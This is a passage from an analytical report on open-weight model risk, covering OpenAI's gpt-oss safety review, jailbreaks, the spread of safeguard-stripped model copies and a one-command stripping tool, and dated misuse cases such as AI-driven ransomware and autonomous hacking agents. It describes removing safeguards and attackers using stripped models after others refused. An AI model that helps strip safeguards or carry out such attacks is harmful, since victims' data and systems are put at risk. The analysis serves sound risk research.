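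The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in lab procedures, reported refusals separately from other failures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Giving the model several tries and keeping the best one, on every test.** OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little from doing it for the rest.
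- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability**, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought it measured something that no other test did.
- **Calculating how much open-weight models add by answering what closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so the result would not be informative.

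METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. METR says OpenAI claims to have adopted 9 of those 17, but METR's table adds up to 8. The discrepancy may come from a request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR counts as only partially addressed.

### After the weights came out

The attack lag for gpt-oss was about a week at most. One user posted a jailbreak that supposedly worked nearly every time, and Pliny the Liberator, who had also jailbroken R1, found another. The blogger thezvi mentioned both just after the launch of GPT-5, which came out in the same week as gpt-oss. The date of the first stripped copy is less certain, but if it came before these jailbreaks, the lag was even shorter.

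The first safety evaluation by a body with no role in the launch took much longer to appear. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation of 30 September included gpt-oss for comparison. According to the AI Incident Database's *oss-20b*, an NBC News investigation found on 10 October that both gpt-oss models could be jailbroken. METR's account of its review followed on 23 October, but METR reviewed OpenAI's method and did not test the model.

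| What counts as the first evaluation | Evaluation lag | Gap, with an attack lag of 0 to 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests, reported by OpenAI | 0 days | −7 to 0 days |
| CAISI's comparison | 56 days | 49 to 56 days |
| NBC News's jailbreaks | 66 days | 59 to 66 days |

SecureBio's tests don't really qualify as independent, because OpenAI commissioned them and reported the results itself. If we exclude them, attackers were at least seven weeks ahead of independent evaluators. This gap is less worrying than it would be for R1, because the public already had an estimate, though only from OpenAI, of what gpt-oss could do with its safeguards removed.

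### Who sets the threshold

OpenAI chose the tests and trained the dangerous version, and its own Safety Advisory Group concluded that the result was below High capability. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. When METR asked for them, OpenAI first described a "holistic process". It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

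The exact threshold matters because o3 was close to it. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had dropped ProtocolQA as recommended, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining test. The new TroubleshootingBench makes OpenAI's judgement more convincing because o3 falls short of the experts there too, although OpenAI also designed that test. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would look back on gpt-oss as having met the High threshold. Greenblatt still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

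METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

OpenAI responded to some of these concerns in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said it reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that payment never depends on the results. It had asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

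That is a reasonable explanation for the most expensive part of the work. It is weaker for the rest, because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and outsiders can do at least the first. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared the dangerous abilities of safeguarded and modified models with up to 405 billion parameters, over three times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders might damage the model when removing refusals, as Murphy and colleagues did with their distilled R1 model, but OpenAI could have lent them its own refusal-free version, as it has done for assessors of other models.

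### How the comparison ratchets upward

The second part of OpenAI's case, that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than existing open-weight models, has a different problem, which is that small increases can add up because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If every developer may exceed the best existing open-weight model by 3 points on a test of dangerous capabilities, because 3 points is not a significant advance, then after ten releases the best model could score 30 points higher without any developer having broken the rule.

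Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The blogger thezvi makes the same objection but concedes that once someone else has made the world more dangerous, matching them adds little danger. OpenAI sensibly combined the two rules, but only the absolute threshold, which it has kept private, can stop risk from ratcheting up.

### How long a worst case lasts

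OpenAI measured only the worst case it could produce in the summer of 2025. The weights will stay available while methods of retraining and using them improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Bad time management and giving up too early held the model back in hacking, and better software around the model might fix such failures.

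Attackers might also teach the model what OpenAI had left out of its training. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by putting the data back. The same result suggests that halving the data was not much of a safeguard. Neither conclusion is very secure, because Wallace and colleagues did not try the retraining.

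Repeating malicious fine-tuning tests as methods improve would be a partial remedy. It would give defenders some warning and show developers how much safety margin to leave before the next release, though it could not undo a release already made.

Wallace and colleagues hoped their approach would guide other developers, but there is little public sign that it has become standard practice. In June 2026, Zhang found that developers' risk assessments still routinely described the imagined attacker only vaguely. Steven Adler, who praised the gpt-oss tests, said that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, failed to carry it out, and then quietly dropped the promise.

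## Copies with the safeguards removed

OpenAI privately removed the refusals from gpt-oss because it expected others to do so publicly. People now routinely do this to open-weight models, and many post the modified copies on Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, is one of the most detailed counts of these copies. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

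### Counting the copies

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything posted by 15 accounts with a record of producing stripped models. This turned up 17,727 repositories, the pages where people post a model's files. The company then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them.

| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
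| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of stripped models with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. A repackaged copy is one of these models converted to another file format, usually a compressed one.

GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The count covers only Hugging Face. Other researchers have reached similar totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025 using a different list of keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 models by another method.

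These numbers are large, but models with their safeguards removed are a small part of Hugging Face, which had over two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data. The stripped models together had about 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than one ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family. There were fewer users than downloads, since one person may download the same model several times.

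10a Labs then searched GitHub for software built on stripped models and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to one. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the safeguards being missing. It called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

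The 25% figure is a share of public software projects, not of users or their activity. Most of the projects are obscure, and together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes), an average of seven each. Competent fraudsters also have little reason to publish their code, so the real share of malicious use could be higher or lower.

### What a one-command tool changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards required some knowledge of how the model worked internally. Then a free tool reduced the job to one command. Financial Times reporters used it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

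10a Labs counted about 89 new original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About 49% of people who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who retrained models instead. One account stripped models from 72 families in 79 days.

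The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of 338 a month. The other 155 are still well above the old monthly average of 89. On these figures, the tool explains at most about three quarters of the 249 extra models a month, and less if some of its users would otherwise have removed safeguards another way. But for 21% of originals, the method is unknown, so the tool's share could be larger than 54%.

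Still, the timing suggests that the tool contributed to the jump. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing shortly before September 2025, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable models, and the jump came two months later.

The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Figures from 10a Labs imply only about 800 original models by early March 2026. The developer spoke in May and may have counted repackaged copies, which would account for much of the difference.

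More stripped models did not immediately lead to more software built on them. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, but the rise began months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program with its own model library that runs models on a user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Application developers seem to care more about how easily they can install a model than about how many are available.

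### Why takedowns fail

Most people can't run a large model in its original form. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a powerful home computer can handle. Compression makes the model somewhat less accurate, but usually not enough to make it useless. Compressed versions of every popular model are therefore in steady demand, with or without the safeguards.

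Most of the people who meet this demand repackage models that someone else has stripped of safeguards. 10a Labs found that only 24% of producers, the people who remove the safeguards, also repackage models. Repackagers take whatever models are public, sometimes at other users' request, convert them and post them under their own names. They make 2.4 copies of each original on average, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Commercial products spread in the same way. One company commissioned a model without safeguards for its own service, and other accounts posted 73 repackaged copies of it.

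If Hugging Face deletes an original, these copies remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a host has an 80% chance of finding and deleting each stripped repository, independently of the others. A model with an original and two copies would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of disappearing from the site. But one prolific producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each. A model with an original and nine copies would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). The models in most demand presumably have the most copies, and so are the hardest to remove.

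Even if Hugging Face removed every model whose safeguards had been stripped out, copies would remain on Ollama and on private computers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models outside the monitoring that commercial platforms provide. Many of them probably run ordinary models, but Hugging Face could not switch off the machines running models without safeguards.

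10a Labs cites an account that had posted 936 repackaged copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The company says those copies persist elsewhere, which is very likely true of many of them, but it doesn't say how many it found.

Targeting the repackagers would work better than pursuing over a thousand producers, because there are only a few large repackagers. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads. But much of the repackaging is automated, so others could take it over. Banning the large repackagers would also affect ordinary models. One of the three biggest has posted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them have had their safeguards removed.

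Hugging Face does not ban stripped models as such, but its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a stripped version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a month later the same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, and other accounts openly marketed models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of these models.

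A stricter policy would still leave the model developer's original weights online, and anyone with the tool can remove their safeguards again in minutes. The tool is on GitHub, which told the Financial Times that it allows code that could be used to develop malware because such code has educational value. The tool's developer is already preparing to keep it accessible if platforms start removing stripped models, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

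### How soon the first copy appears

Ideally, the attack lag for stripped copies would be measured for each model from the day the developer released the weights to the day the first stripped copy appeared on Hugging Face. The site's creation dates are accurate for anything uploaded since 2 March 2022, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). But a listing date is only an upper bound on when the model was first stripped, because someone may have kept an earlier copy private or posted it elsewhere. Press reports and published tests give looser upper bounds.

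| Model | Weights release | Earliest dated evidence of a stripped version | Attack lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 70B version | 20 January 2025 | FAR.AI's published test, 3 February 2025 | At most 14 days |
| Google's Gemma 4 | Release day | The tool developer's own statement | 90 minutes |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026, if the planned hold lasted exactly two weeks | Anthropic's tests, September 2026 | At most 33 days |
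| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Advertised on Hugging Face by 11 November 2026 | At most 7 days |

The sample is tiny and not random. It includes only models that someone had a reason to test or write about, and people probably remove the safeguards from famous models sooner. Obscure models might keep theirs for months or indefinitely.

The entries are also uneven. Murphy and colleagues made their version of R1 for research. The release date for GLM-5.3 comes from the plan that Axios reported. Stokel-Walker describes the Kimi copy from its maker's advertisement, which doesn't prove that the copy works. The 90 minutes for Gemma 4 is how long the developer claims it took to remove the safeguards, and the result may have become available for others to download later than that.

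The Gemma figure is still plausible, because the reporters needed less than ten minutes for Llama 3.3. Sokhansanj also found that, as early as 2023, the number of stripped models tended to jump after major releases, which suggests that people were waiting for new models even when stripping them was harder. For a popular model of moderate size, a lag of zero or one day now seems a reasonable guess.

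When the attack lag is zero, the gap equals the evaluation lag. An independent evaluator who waits for the weights would have to test the model and publish the results within hours to finish before a copy with the safeguards removed appears. Google said its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch, but those are internal, so they don't reduce the gap as measured here.

### What a stripped copy can do

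A model that never refuses may still give bad answers, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured willingness to answer separately from knowledge. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

To test willingness, they asked 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded how often each model complied. To test knowledge, they used a multiple-choice exam of nearly 4,000 questions on the same fields. The exam questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. Multiplying the two scores gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

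effective dangerous capability = exam accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after someone removes the safeguards.

In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Exam accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The model had the knowledge all along. If the smallest and largest models both went from 5% to 95% compliance, which is a simplification, the results would be:

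| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards, but the large one is clearly more dangerous without them. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing only the safeguarded version is misleading, and their results support this well.

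The formula probably understates the difference between small and large models. Each exam question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would score 25%. A model that could answer 40% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 55%, and one that could answer 80% would score 85%. By that measure, the largest model can answer twice as many questions as the smallest, not one and a half times as many.

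On the other hand, the absolute numbers may be too high. Picking the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the exam. They also studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

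Removing safeguards can damage a model, but attackers can often avoid this by editing the weights directly instead of retraining. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the models, the quality of their answers to ordinary trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. When they edited the weights directly, quality hardly changed.

Copies that strangers post online are less reliable than ones made by researchers. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied 80% of the time on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. Some stripped models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. A stripped model's size therefore seems to have little effect on whether it helps but a large effect on how good the help is.

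Most of the thousands of copies on Hugging Face are small models. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found, because they are the easiest to run on a laptop. The total is therefore a much better measure of demand for unrestricted chatbots than of the risk of a catastrophe. A single working copy of one very capable model could matter more for severe risks than all the small ones together.

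Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared newer models with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to strip of their safeguards. A team from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

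### Whether size buys time

The most capable models might be stripped of their safeguards later than small ones, because altering a large model takes more memory than a laptop has. Even with eight high-end graphics chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their own toolkit on the 405-billion-parameter Llama. They separately retrained a compressed version of it, but could not edit its weights directly. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about four times as large as that Llama model.

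Murphy and colleagues retrained only a distilled version of R1, so their result doesn't show how quickly outsiders can strip a very large model. The 2026 cases are better evidence, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were among the strongest open-weight models available. Outsiders stripped them within 33 days and 7 days, respectively. Size may well delay the first stripped copy by days, and it certainly limits who can make one. But once someone with access to a cluster of chips has stripped a model and posted the result, others can download it without repeating the work, and repackagers can compress it.

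The hardware needed to run the copy is a more lasting obstacle. V4 Pro is far too big for a home computer's memory, so a user would have to rent suitable machines or accept a heavily compressed version. This keeps casual users away from the most dangerous models but does little to stop a well-funded criminal group or a government.

### Legitimate users

Many people who download stripped models don't intend to hurt anyone. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots, as WYSU reports. Others want fiction or pornography that the original models would refuse to write. The tool's developer objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

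Refusals can also hinder defence. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an attacker had used an autonomous AI agent to break into some of its internal data. Its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). They apparently used the ordinary GLM-5.2, so the incident is a better argument for open-weight models than for copies with the safeguards removed.

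These benefits are a good reason not to treat every stripped copy as an attack in the everyday sense. But they don't lengthen the attack lag, because a criminal can download the same file as a security researcher.

It is harder to say whether sites should offer such files to everyone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is different from distributing it without restriction on a mass scale. The difference mattered more before the one-command tool existed. It still matters for the largest models, which few people can strip on their own. A site hosting stripped copies of those models could ask for some evidence of who is downloading them and why without shutting out serious researchers. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make models easier to strip, told Stokel-Walker,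 "I honestly feel a bit torn."

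## Recorded misuse of open image, video and language models

A copy of a model with its safeguards removed shows that people could misuse the model, but not that anyone has. The misuse lag ends at the first documented harm, and estimating it requires separate dates for when misuse became possible, when someone demonstrated it, and when it first hurt someone. News reports often treat a demonstration as harm.

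It also matters whether the open weights made a difference, which they did if the person responsible could not have got similar help, at similar cost and risk, from a model hosted on someone else's servers. Misuse one day after release is a weak argument against publishing weights if a hosted service would have given the same help.

Image and video generators offer the clearest evidence of harm to identifiable people. Even for these tools, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Individual cases can help establish when harm first occurred, but not how much followed.

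### Stable Diffusion and a leak before release

On 22 August 2022, the London company Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a typed description into a picture. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, compared the model to OpenAI's DALL-E, with the crucial difference that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it and run it at home.

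The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records misuse on 17 August, five days before the release. Users of the message board 4chan had reportedly obtained a leaked copy of the model and used it to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) of celebrities.

The misuse lag is therefore −5 days, counted from the official release. The leak could arguably count as the weights release, since outsiders could first download the model then, and the lag would be zero or slightly more. Either way, an evaluator who waited for the official release would have been too late. The exact day is uncertain because the database entry rests on a single news report.

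Stability AI included a filter that blocked sexual scenes, but said on release day that users could adjust or remove it, according to the Taipei Times (2022). The newspaper's writer used the model to make fake photographs of Boris Johnson and Tom Cruise, some good enough to fool a gullible reader. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Stability AI had restricted sexual content in version 2 by the end of November. People could keep using the first version.

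Deepfake pornography began to spread several years before Stable Diffusion, when a Reddit user posted clips with the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of porn actors, according to the Associated Press (2023). Stable Diffusion made such abuse easier because a typed description was enough. A hosted generator with no filter would have made it just as easy, so the important difference was probably that nobody could refuse a request or close an account. Publishing the weights guaranteed this, but a careless host could have had much the same effect.

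### Wan 2.1 and its unconfirmed victims

Alibaba released its video generator Wan 2.1 in February 2025. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* puts the release on a Tuesday, which was the 25th, while Alibaba (2025) announced it on Wednesday the 26th. The time difference between China and the United States may explain the different dates.

About 24 hours after Wan 2.1 was released, hobbyists had shared dozens of short pornographic videos made with it. At least two people had also published versions of the model modified to produce pornography, and each version already had hundreds of downloads.

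The one-day figure is the lag to a demonstration, which many readers would already count as misuse. 404 Media did not identify any real person in a Wan 2.1 video, and a pornographic video of nobody in particular has no obvious victim. Real victims very likely followed soon afterwards, however. 404 Media found members of a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography who were excited about the model, and one of them shared a video made with it. The site that offered the modified versions banned non-consensual pornography, but it could not stop users from making it on their own computers.

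People could make the modified versions only because they had the weights. But the Telegram channel's members already had alternatives. They had been using Hunyuan, an open video model from Tencent, for a couple of months, and hosted services were also available. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that several video generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic guardrails, and that people were already using them widely to make nonconsensual porn. One was the online service Pixverse.

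Wan 2.1 therefore improved quality and privacy more than it made anything new possible. The Telegram user praised it for handling more complicated motion than Hunyuan. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss, and this one has the same weakness, because Wan 2.1 then became the baseline for the next release.

### PromptLock, a prototype reported as an attack

Most of the dated evidence of language model misuse concerns malware. On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET announced the discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. This program, which ESET named PromptLock, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write malicious code as it ran. OpenAI had released the model 21 days before the announcement.

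ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. It had not seen the program used in any attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept. Some coverage was less careful. CyberInsider, for example, wrote in a headline that researchers had discovered PromptLock "in the wild", though it mentioned in the article that the program might be an experiment.

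PromptLock was an experiment by researchers at New York University, who uploaded the program to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET learned this two days after announcing its discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. It added a correction on 3 September, eight days after the announcement. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, said the "in the wild" description had helped the story spread, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

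PromptLock shows that someone could build working ransomware on gpt-oss within 21 days of the model's release, but it hurt nobody. Taking the first headlines at face value would have meant wrongly recording a misuse lag of 21 days. Prototypes can also end up in databases alongside real attacks. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although it makes clear that the program caused no harm.

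| Model | Weights release | First demonstrated misuse | First documented harm | Misuse lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022, after a leak | By 17 August 2022 | 17 August 2022 | −5 days, or about 0 from the leak |
| Wan 2.1 | 25 February 2025 | About a day later | No confirmed victim in 404 Media's report | Unknown |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | PromptLock, by 26 August 2025 | None from PromptLock | Unknown |

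The experiment still helps show what open weights offer an attacker. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) had the model survey a computer, pick out valuable files, write code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and compose a ransom note that referred to the victim's own data. No human took part once the program had started. They tested only open models, partly because cloud providers block ransomware-related requests and may suspend the account, and partly because anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and run it without depending on a provider.

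The program could also connect to a commercial service, so open weights were not technically necessary. They mainly removed the risk of getting caught or cut off. Raz and colleagues used no jailbreak, although the models refused a few of the tasks. Harmful use can therefore begin before anyone has a jailbreak or a stripped copy, so a model's misuse lag can be shorter than its attack lag.

In the same month, Anthropic revealed that a criminal had used its hosted model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. CyberScoop mentions the case alongside PromptLock, which used an open-weight model. Only the Claude case caused harm, but Anthropic could at least detect the misuse on its own service and disclose it.

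### LAMEHUG and an open model used as a service

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The attackers had taken over email accounts and were posing as ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails carried malware that CERT-UA called LAMEHUG. One version had a file name that made it look like an uncensored AI image generator. CERT-UA linked the attack, with medium confidence, to APT28, a hacking group connected to Russian military intelligence.

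The LAMEHUG malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, the malware sent the model descriptions of what the attackers wanted and received one-line Windows commands in return. It ran these commands to gather information about the computer and collect documents, then sent the results to the attackers. CERT-UA heard about the emails on 10 July, so the first infection may have been earlier.

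LAMEHUG used Qwen, an open-weight model, as a hosted service through Hugging Face's programming interface, so the attackers did not need their own copy. The host could in principle have logged and blocked the requests. A closed model would probably have worked too, because system administrators ask for similar commands every day and there is little reason to refuse.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that IBM's security researchers thought LameHug's main novelty was that attackers could change tactics during an attack without sending new malware. That advantage doesn't depend on open weights. Open weights may have helped the attackers indirectly, because any company can host Qwen. If Hugging Face had closed the attackers' account, they could have moved to another host, and Alibaba could not have stopped them.

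### Attacks in 2026

Reports of attacks involving AI became much more common in 2026. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of such reports, had 289 entries by 17 November. Of these, 177 were from 2026, 80 from 2025 and 27 from 2024. In 79 of the 2026 cases (45%), the AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself, up from 13 cases (16%) in 2025.

Few of these cases can be used to calculate a misuse lag. The model's name is known in only 119 of the 289 cases (41%), and 57 cases have two or more independent publishers. The list also includes attacks that used closed models, so the increase does not measure the effect of open weights.

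Even when a report names the developer of a misused model, the time between the model's release and its misuse may be unclear. On 30 July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) dates one of the sessions to 5 May but gives neither the model's version nor where it was running. The session took place 11 days after the weights were released if the model was V4 Pro, or 470 days after if it was the original R1.

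The AI's contribution to the harm was also fairly small. When its first attempts failed, the agent searched for other known flaws, chose the most promising ones and tried to exploit three of them by itself. It failed each time because the targets required a login or had turned off the vulnerable feature. The hacker stole some data by exploiting a different flaw manually. Unit 42 concluded that the campaign had limited impact and had not fully compromised any of its intended targets, but was more worried about how quickly the hacker was improving the set-up.

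Unit 42's later reports describe more serious misuse. *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), published on 21 October, describes someone who bypassed AI safety controls while stealing login details, copying databases and planning telephone fraud. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published in November, describes attackers who used a free agent framework called Cairn to breach their targets autonomously. Unit 42 lists DeepSeek among the topics of both reports. But a DeepSeek model can run on DeepSeek's servers, another company's or the attacker's own, and a hosting company can cut the attacker off in all but the last case.

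State-linked hackers also use these models. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups favour DeepSeek's models partly because they are easy to customise, which is an advantage of open weights. But TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.

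### An attacker whom other models refused

The best evidence that open weights made a difference comes from Taiwan. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes one person who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The attacker broke into universities and emergency services providers and took medical and other personal data.

The attacker first tried commercial models. They helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit vulnerabilities, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models with their safeguards intact also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law. The attacker then turned to models with their safeguards removed, running on local hardware.

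This is close to a natural experiment, since the same person tried all three kinds of model with the same goals, and only the stripped ones did the offensive work. A ban on stripped copies would not have prevented this if the attacker could strip a model without help, but doing so would have required open weights.

Acronis also found that the stripped models were less effective and short of computing power. The agents produced more data than one person could easily handle and made many mistakes. They had instructions not to bother the attacker, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside the scope of their task. The better models' refusals therefore seem to have made the attacks less effective, but did not prevent them.

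Other attackers have had more success with hosted models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco's Talos research group collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers had been using cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Acronis could not tell whether the commercial models would have refused a more deceptive attacker in Taiwan. Open weights may therefore matter most to people who can download a model but can't write prompts that get past a hosted model's safeguards.

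### Why private misuse leaves few records

Nobody can monitor a downloaded model the way a host monitors its own service. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI could not have reported anyone for using PromptLock, because PromptLock ran gpt-oss on local hardware and sent nothing to OpenAI.

Because of this difference, a list of confirmed incidents will undercount misuse of open-weight models relative to hosted ones, even if both are equally common. For its highest grade of evidence, *AI Hacking Incidents* requires a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as the provider's records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. When someone runs a downloaded model privately, there are no provider records, and investigators can recover the prompts or malware only if the attacker makes a mistake or they get access to the right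 computer.

Some attackers use other people's computers instead of their own. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Markovic (2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. An investigation would lead first to the owner of the hijacked machine, who is also a victim.

Investigators also need time to report misuse. Unit 42 published its findings on the 5 May DeepSeek session 86 days after it took place. If that delay is at all typical, a lack of reports in the first several weeks after a release is very weak evidence that misuse has not begun.

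An invented example shows how little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody causes harm with a new model in its first month. If the model is hosted and monitored, suppose that harm would become public within the month 80% of the time. If it runs on private machines, suppose the figure is 10%. After a month without any reports, the probability that harm has occurred is:

- hosted: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%
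- private: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

A quiet month should be very reassuring about the hosted model but should barely change anyone's mind about the private one.

This weakens an argument that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made in the autumn of 2026. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. His argument works better against people who predicted an immediate disaster, because a collapse of public infrastructure would not stay hidden for 86 days. Password theft could, so a lack of reports about it is not evidence that little has changed.

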